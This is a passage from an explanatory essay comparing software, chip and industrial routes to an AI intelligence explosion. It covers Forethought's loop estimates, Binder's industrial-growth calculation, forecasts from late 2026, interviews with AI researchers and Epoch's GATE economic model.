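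Erdil and Besiroglu also tested whether AI workers would be cheap enough to multiply quickly. From a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power, they calculated that the hardware to replace one worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20 per cent of its output would grow by about 30 per cent a year, even if technology did not improve. Delays of a few years in putting investment to use lowered the rate only slightly. But the estimate covers computing and electricity, not robot bodies, and it assumes AI software is as efficient as the brain.

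Overall, they thought widespread automation was about as likely as not to lead to explosive growth by the end of the century. Explosive growth would not necessarily mean a fast takeoff. If growth took 30 years to climb from 3 per cent to 30 per cent a year, the economy would by then be doubling in less than three years, but governments and companies would have had decades of warning.

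## Which route would be faster, and which do forecasters expect?

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, compares the software loop, in which AI would improve its own software, with two slower ones. AI would design better chips in the chip technology loop, and AI and robots would make more chips in the chip production loop.

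| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI has to take over | All research and engineering at AI companies | All research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | All labour in building and running chip factories, including mining and transport |
| Main delay | About three months to train a new model | Months to adapt factories, then many months to print the new chips | Years to build new factories |
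| Room for improvement | About a trillionfold | About a millionfold | About 100,000-fold on Earth |
| Chance that this loop alone makes AI progress accelerate | 50% | 65% | 80% |

The room for improvement is measured in effective compute, the computing power that would give the same results with today's methods. For software, Forethought supposes that training the first AI as good as top human experts will take 10^29 calculations. A person learns with about 10^24, so matching the brain would be a 100,000-fold gain, and Forethought guesses that a further ten-millionfold gain might be possible. For chips, the estimate assumes improvement up to a physical limit on how little energy a calculation can use, though present chip technology would allow only about a 100-fold gain. These are rough guesses, but a fast takeoff would need only a small part of the possible gains. On past trends, a roughly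 thousandfold gain brings a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work happens entirely on computers and AI companies can produce the training data from their own projects. Chip research will probably take longer, because much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices, the tasks are more varied, and checking an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production also needs capable robots, so it comes last.

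Software also has by far the shortest generation time. If generation times were three months for software, one year for chip technology and three years for chip production, then in three years the software loop would run 12 times, the chip technology loop three times and the chip production loop once. This fits 80,000 Hours' estimates that an explosion in algorithms would take months and a takeoff that depends on chips and robots would take years. But generation times could shrink as AI improves. Forethought thinks AI progress could conceivably become 100 times as fast as today, with effective compute doubling every day. Its evidence that hardware could grow that fast is that fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days, which is weak evidence about chip factories.

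### Why the slower loops look surer

The chip production loop depends least on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so its return is about 1 before anyone improves the robots, and any improvement raises it further. Scarce minerals could lower the return, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. The software loop doesn't start with that return, because all its gains have to come from discoveries. In their note on whether AI progress would accelerate, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for its return, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the loop could easily be too weak for progress to keep accelerating.

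For chip technology, they start with the historical return of about 5. They cut it to 3 because thinking is only part of chip research, double it to 6 because better chips also allow a company to train more capable models, and reduce it to 4 because the easy discoveries run out. They would go a little lower, since many experts think current chip technology is near its limits. Together, the three numerical adjustments multiply the starting figure by 0.8. The chip data is uncertain enough that the historical return could be 1, in which case the same adjustments would give 0.8 and the loop would fade. The 65 per cent therefore depends heavily on the same data as the 13 per cent automation threshold.

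All three probabilities assume that AI already does all the work in the loop and that regulation or conflict does not interfere. "Surer" therefore means surer once robots can mine, build and run a factory without people, which is the hardest of the three conditions to meet. A loop can also accelerate but still be too slow for a fast takeoff. For example, chip production would be too slow if its output doubled in six years, then five, then four.

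The loops' returns add up, as in the growth model with four activities, so loops that would each fade alone can accelerate together. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined and at 90 per cent for all three loops. Since adding a loop can only help, these figures imply four separate cases:

- **50 per cent:** software is enough by itself.
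- **25 per cent:** software is too weak alone, but software and better chips are enough.
- **15 per cent:** acceleration also requires robots that build chip factories.
- **10 per cent:** even all three loops together are too weak.

These estimates imply a 40 per cent chance that AI progress could accelerate, but only with help from gains outside software. Forethought calls the three successful cases a software, an AI-technology and a full-stack intelligence explosion. The combined figures would be higher if the loops were independent. The first two have separate chances of 50 and 65 per cent, so at least one would then succeed 82.5 per cent of the time, even without adding their returns. But the loops could fail for some of the same reasons. For instance, all of them would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research.

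### Factories that build factories

The chip production loop could be part of a larger industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories of every kind. The most detailed estimate of its speed is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that AI can do all the work people do, but that technology otherwise stays as it is.

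The calculation uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Suppose that factories worth 100 produce goods worth 120 a year, and that materials and repairs use up 30. The remaining 90 can become new factories and robots, so the stock grows by 90 per cent a year and doubles in about 13 months. If people consume half of the 90, it doubles in about 22 months. With hundreds of industries, the calculation must also find a mix of output that gives each industry enough from the others to keep growing. John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix that grows fastest.

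From the 2017 tables, Binder gets a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years after allowing for construction delays. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output because there aren't enough workers to staff many more factories. Robots could staff them cheaply. A $30,000 robot that ran day and night in place of a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

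The start would be slower. Robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce today, so total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two. By Christiano's test this would probably be a slow takeoff, although Binder counts physical goods rather than the money value of output. Because the calculation holds technology fixed, growth would eventually settle at a constant exponential rate instead of continuing to accelerate.

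*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a simpler example and gets a longer doubling time. New power plants and advanced factories take one to three years to build. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them were doing so at any time, their number would grow by 75 per cent every two years and double about every two and a half. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses a case for weekly doubling, which would require technology far beyond today's.

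The main advantage of Binder's estimate is that it doesn't depend on the disputed returns to research. It also helps answer the worry that jobs AI can't do would hold back growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The estimate's weakness is that the tables show what industries bought in an ordinary year, not what it would cost to expand all of them at once. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average, and that it can't grow much faster until new factories open. Supplies of high-precision gears would currently limit humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, 30 times present output. Binder expects tens of millions of robots of all kinds within a few years. The gear shortage would be temporary,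 but it shows why growth could be much slower in the first few years than later.

### Software first, then industry

The routes could also follow one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a sequence in which AI first becomes far better at research, then speeds up technology in general, including robotics, and finally industry expands. More power stations and chip factories then provide computing power for more AI. Industry could begin to speed up before robots were good enough to replace its workers, because people would build the first robots, with AI designing them and directing the work.

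The middle step depends on how much extra thinking can achieve without more laboratories. The paper estimates that achieving a century of technological progress within a decade would require a thousandfold increase in research effort, or a ten-thousandfold increase if experiments hold research back. It projects that AI research effort will grow at least ten-billionfold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers, which leaves a very large margin for error. But a footnote crediting Philip Trammell gives a less favourable model, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do at the same time. In that model, ten million times as much effort raises technological progress only from 1.5 to about 20 per cent a year, even if ideas never get harder to find. The paper acknowledges that the case is then no longer clear.

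Forethought describes three ways the loops might follow one another:

- **Gradual:** software and chip design are too weak to accelerate, so progress continues at about its 2020–24 pace until robots and new factories slowly speed it up.
- **Bumpy:** software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then stalls, and chips and factories start a second acceleration later.
- **Rapid:** software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in chips and factories before software runs out of room.

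Only the rapid path is clearly a fast takeoff from start to finish. The bumpy path could produce an intelligence explosion that leaves most of the economy unchanged for years. In the gradual path, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after a long industrial expansion, which is close to the many-field account. All three paths can end with very fast growth, so we couldn't tell from the final speed which loop had started it.

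### One company or many industries

An explosion in software would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms. Forethought thinks it would most likely happen in the United States, perhaps inside a single company. Small leads would matter a great deal, because if software efficiency doubled every month, a company three months ahead would have software eight times as efficient as its rival's. That advantage would shrink if the rival stole or rediscovered the methods.

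If progress also needed better chips, more countries would have influence, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control important parts of chip manufacturing. A full-stack explosion would also involve mining, construction and energy, and might favour countries such as China and Saudi Arabia that can expand industry quickly and permit new projects easily. In the podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI but win the industrial one.

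Even if more countries take part at the start, some could end up far ahead. Binder points out that when an economy doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times the output of its rival. Such a country would also need few workers or soldiers, so a small population would no longer limit its military power. The industrial route would give other countries more time to notice and respond, but those that did not take part could fall behind almost as badly as they would in the software route.

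### The forecasts of November 2026

Forecasters disagree mostly about the software loop. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind, which he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, then compared expectations with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published on 27 November.

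| Forecaster | AI takes over AI research | AI surpasses top experts in general |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Probably in 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | Within a couple of years | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Over 50% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | No separate date | About 20% chance before 2029; even odds of full automation by 2040 |

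The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. The forecasts then changed a great deal after METR found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. The group takes this to mean that AI progress has become about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of that much acceleration by November.

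The group used several methods to estimate when the AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Its full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the rise in how much each benchmark point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
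| Continuing the rise in AI's share of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Continuing the growth in productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods behind them are not independent, because most use METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures or what staff say about their own productivity. If METR's doubling partly reflects better training methods, or if progress has jumped to a faster but steady pace, several of these dates would move later together. The straight-line method doesn't need progress to accelerate further, but it assumes that AI's research judgement will keep improving as fast as it has recently. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

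Earlier in 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away. Patel changed that forecast mainly because of progress in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving famous open problems in 2026. Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better, because mathematicians value new theories as well as proofs, while AI companies mainly want any method that makes training cheaper or models more capable. A model that tries ideas persistently and borrows from many fields might find many such methods. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led over 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

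This is a good argument that AI can do useful research without being brilliant at asking questions. But a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas checking a new training method may require training a large model. The comparison with mathematics assumes that small experiments will reliably show what works at full scale, which is the main uncertainty about the software loop. Patel does not think that current models can do all office work, and he still holds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that their inability to learn on the job makes them less productive. The forecast assumes that faster AI research will fix such weaknesses.

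Erdil and Kokotajlo trace their disagreement to the software loop. Both estimate the chance that, within the next three years, such a loop will improve software by many powers of ten on fixed chips and data, fitting perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil puts it at 10 to 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at above 50 per cent. Most of this gap could come from how much progress they expect the loop to produce, even if they agreed about when AI would take over research. Suppose both gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would take over research before 2029. If Kokotajlo then gave the loop an 85 per cent chance of producing that much progress and Erdil gave it 33 per cent, their forecasts would be 51 and 20 per cent.

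Forethought's 50 per cent estimate for software assumes that AI has already taken over the research, and doesn't cover when that might happen. Someone who accepted it and gave AI a 40 per cent chance of taking over research before 2029 would put the chance of an accelerating loop by then at 20 per cent. That is about the same as Erdil's figure, although his definition of an explosion is more demanding.

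Erdil's median of 2040 is consistent with the broad-automation argument, in which AI gradually learns most kinds of work as chips and data accumulate. But he has moved towards the other side since 2025, when he called an intelligence explosion implausible and did not expect AI that could transform the economy before about 2045. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

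Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for a takeoff lasting several years, has also become more worried about a sudden one. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary, in which Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Most of the forecasters who expect a fast takeoff soon expect it to come through software, because only the software loop could repeat often enough to transform AI by 2028. Forethought, however, thinks this loop is the least likely of the three to keep accelerating by itself.

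### What AI researchers told interviewers

The forecasters above are a small group who often talk to one another. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

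Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Computing power came up as a limit in eleven interviews, and data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a revolutionary idea in advance, so it is hard to train a model to produce one. That difficulty matters much less if most progress comes from many small improvements, as Patel believes.

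The two groups also see different evidence. Company researchers see the pace of progress firsthand, and one who used to work at a leading company said that earlier objections had turned out to be false. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies, which also have a financial reason to exaggerate. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one said colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as a crackpot. Field and colleagues did not randomly select the 182 people they invited, so we can't infer from the numbers what AI researchers in general believe. The interviews also took place before the acceleration at Anthropic.

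Half of the 20 people who gave a clear view expected companies to keep research-capable AI for their own use. They thought it would be worth more in-house than on sale, and would help competitors if released. In that case, a software explosion might be well under way before it affected the economy, whereas an industrial explosion would need new mines, power stations and factories that anyone could see.

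### A model of the economic loop

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, concentrates on the economic loop. The first of its three parts turns investment in chips and AI research into effective compute, the second calculates which jobs AI can do with that much compute, and the third calculates how much the economy then produces. Part of that output goes back into AI, and the cycle repeats.

Users of *GATE* choose its assumptions, a few of which largely determine how fast the takeoff is. One is the gap between the computing power AI needs to start doing a substantial share of tasks and the computing power it needs to do them all. A wider gap spreads automation over decades instead of making it sudden. Other assumptions set how easily AI work can make up for scarce human work, and how much more it costs to expand chip production quickly. Because *GATE* includes both of these bottlenecks, it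 can produce slow takeoffs as well as fast ones.

Some of the model's simplifications probably make growth too fast. A single planner invests for the benefit of everyone, whereas real companies compete and hesitate. In the basic version, the planner also knows exactly how AI will develop. The model leaves out shortages of training data and does not separate physical work from thinking, although robots have improved more slowly than chatbots.

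*GATE* also makes a simplification that works the other way, by letting AI improve AI software and chips but not technology in the rest of the economy. Its designers left out these wider improvements partly because including them often makes output in the equations infinite, which their method can't handle. In models of this kind, growth usually levels off once AI does all the work. *GATE* can therefore show how investment and automation might speed each other up, but it can't be used to test whether discoveries in medicine, materials or engineering would add to the acceleration.
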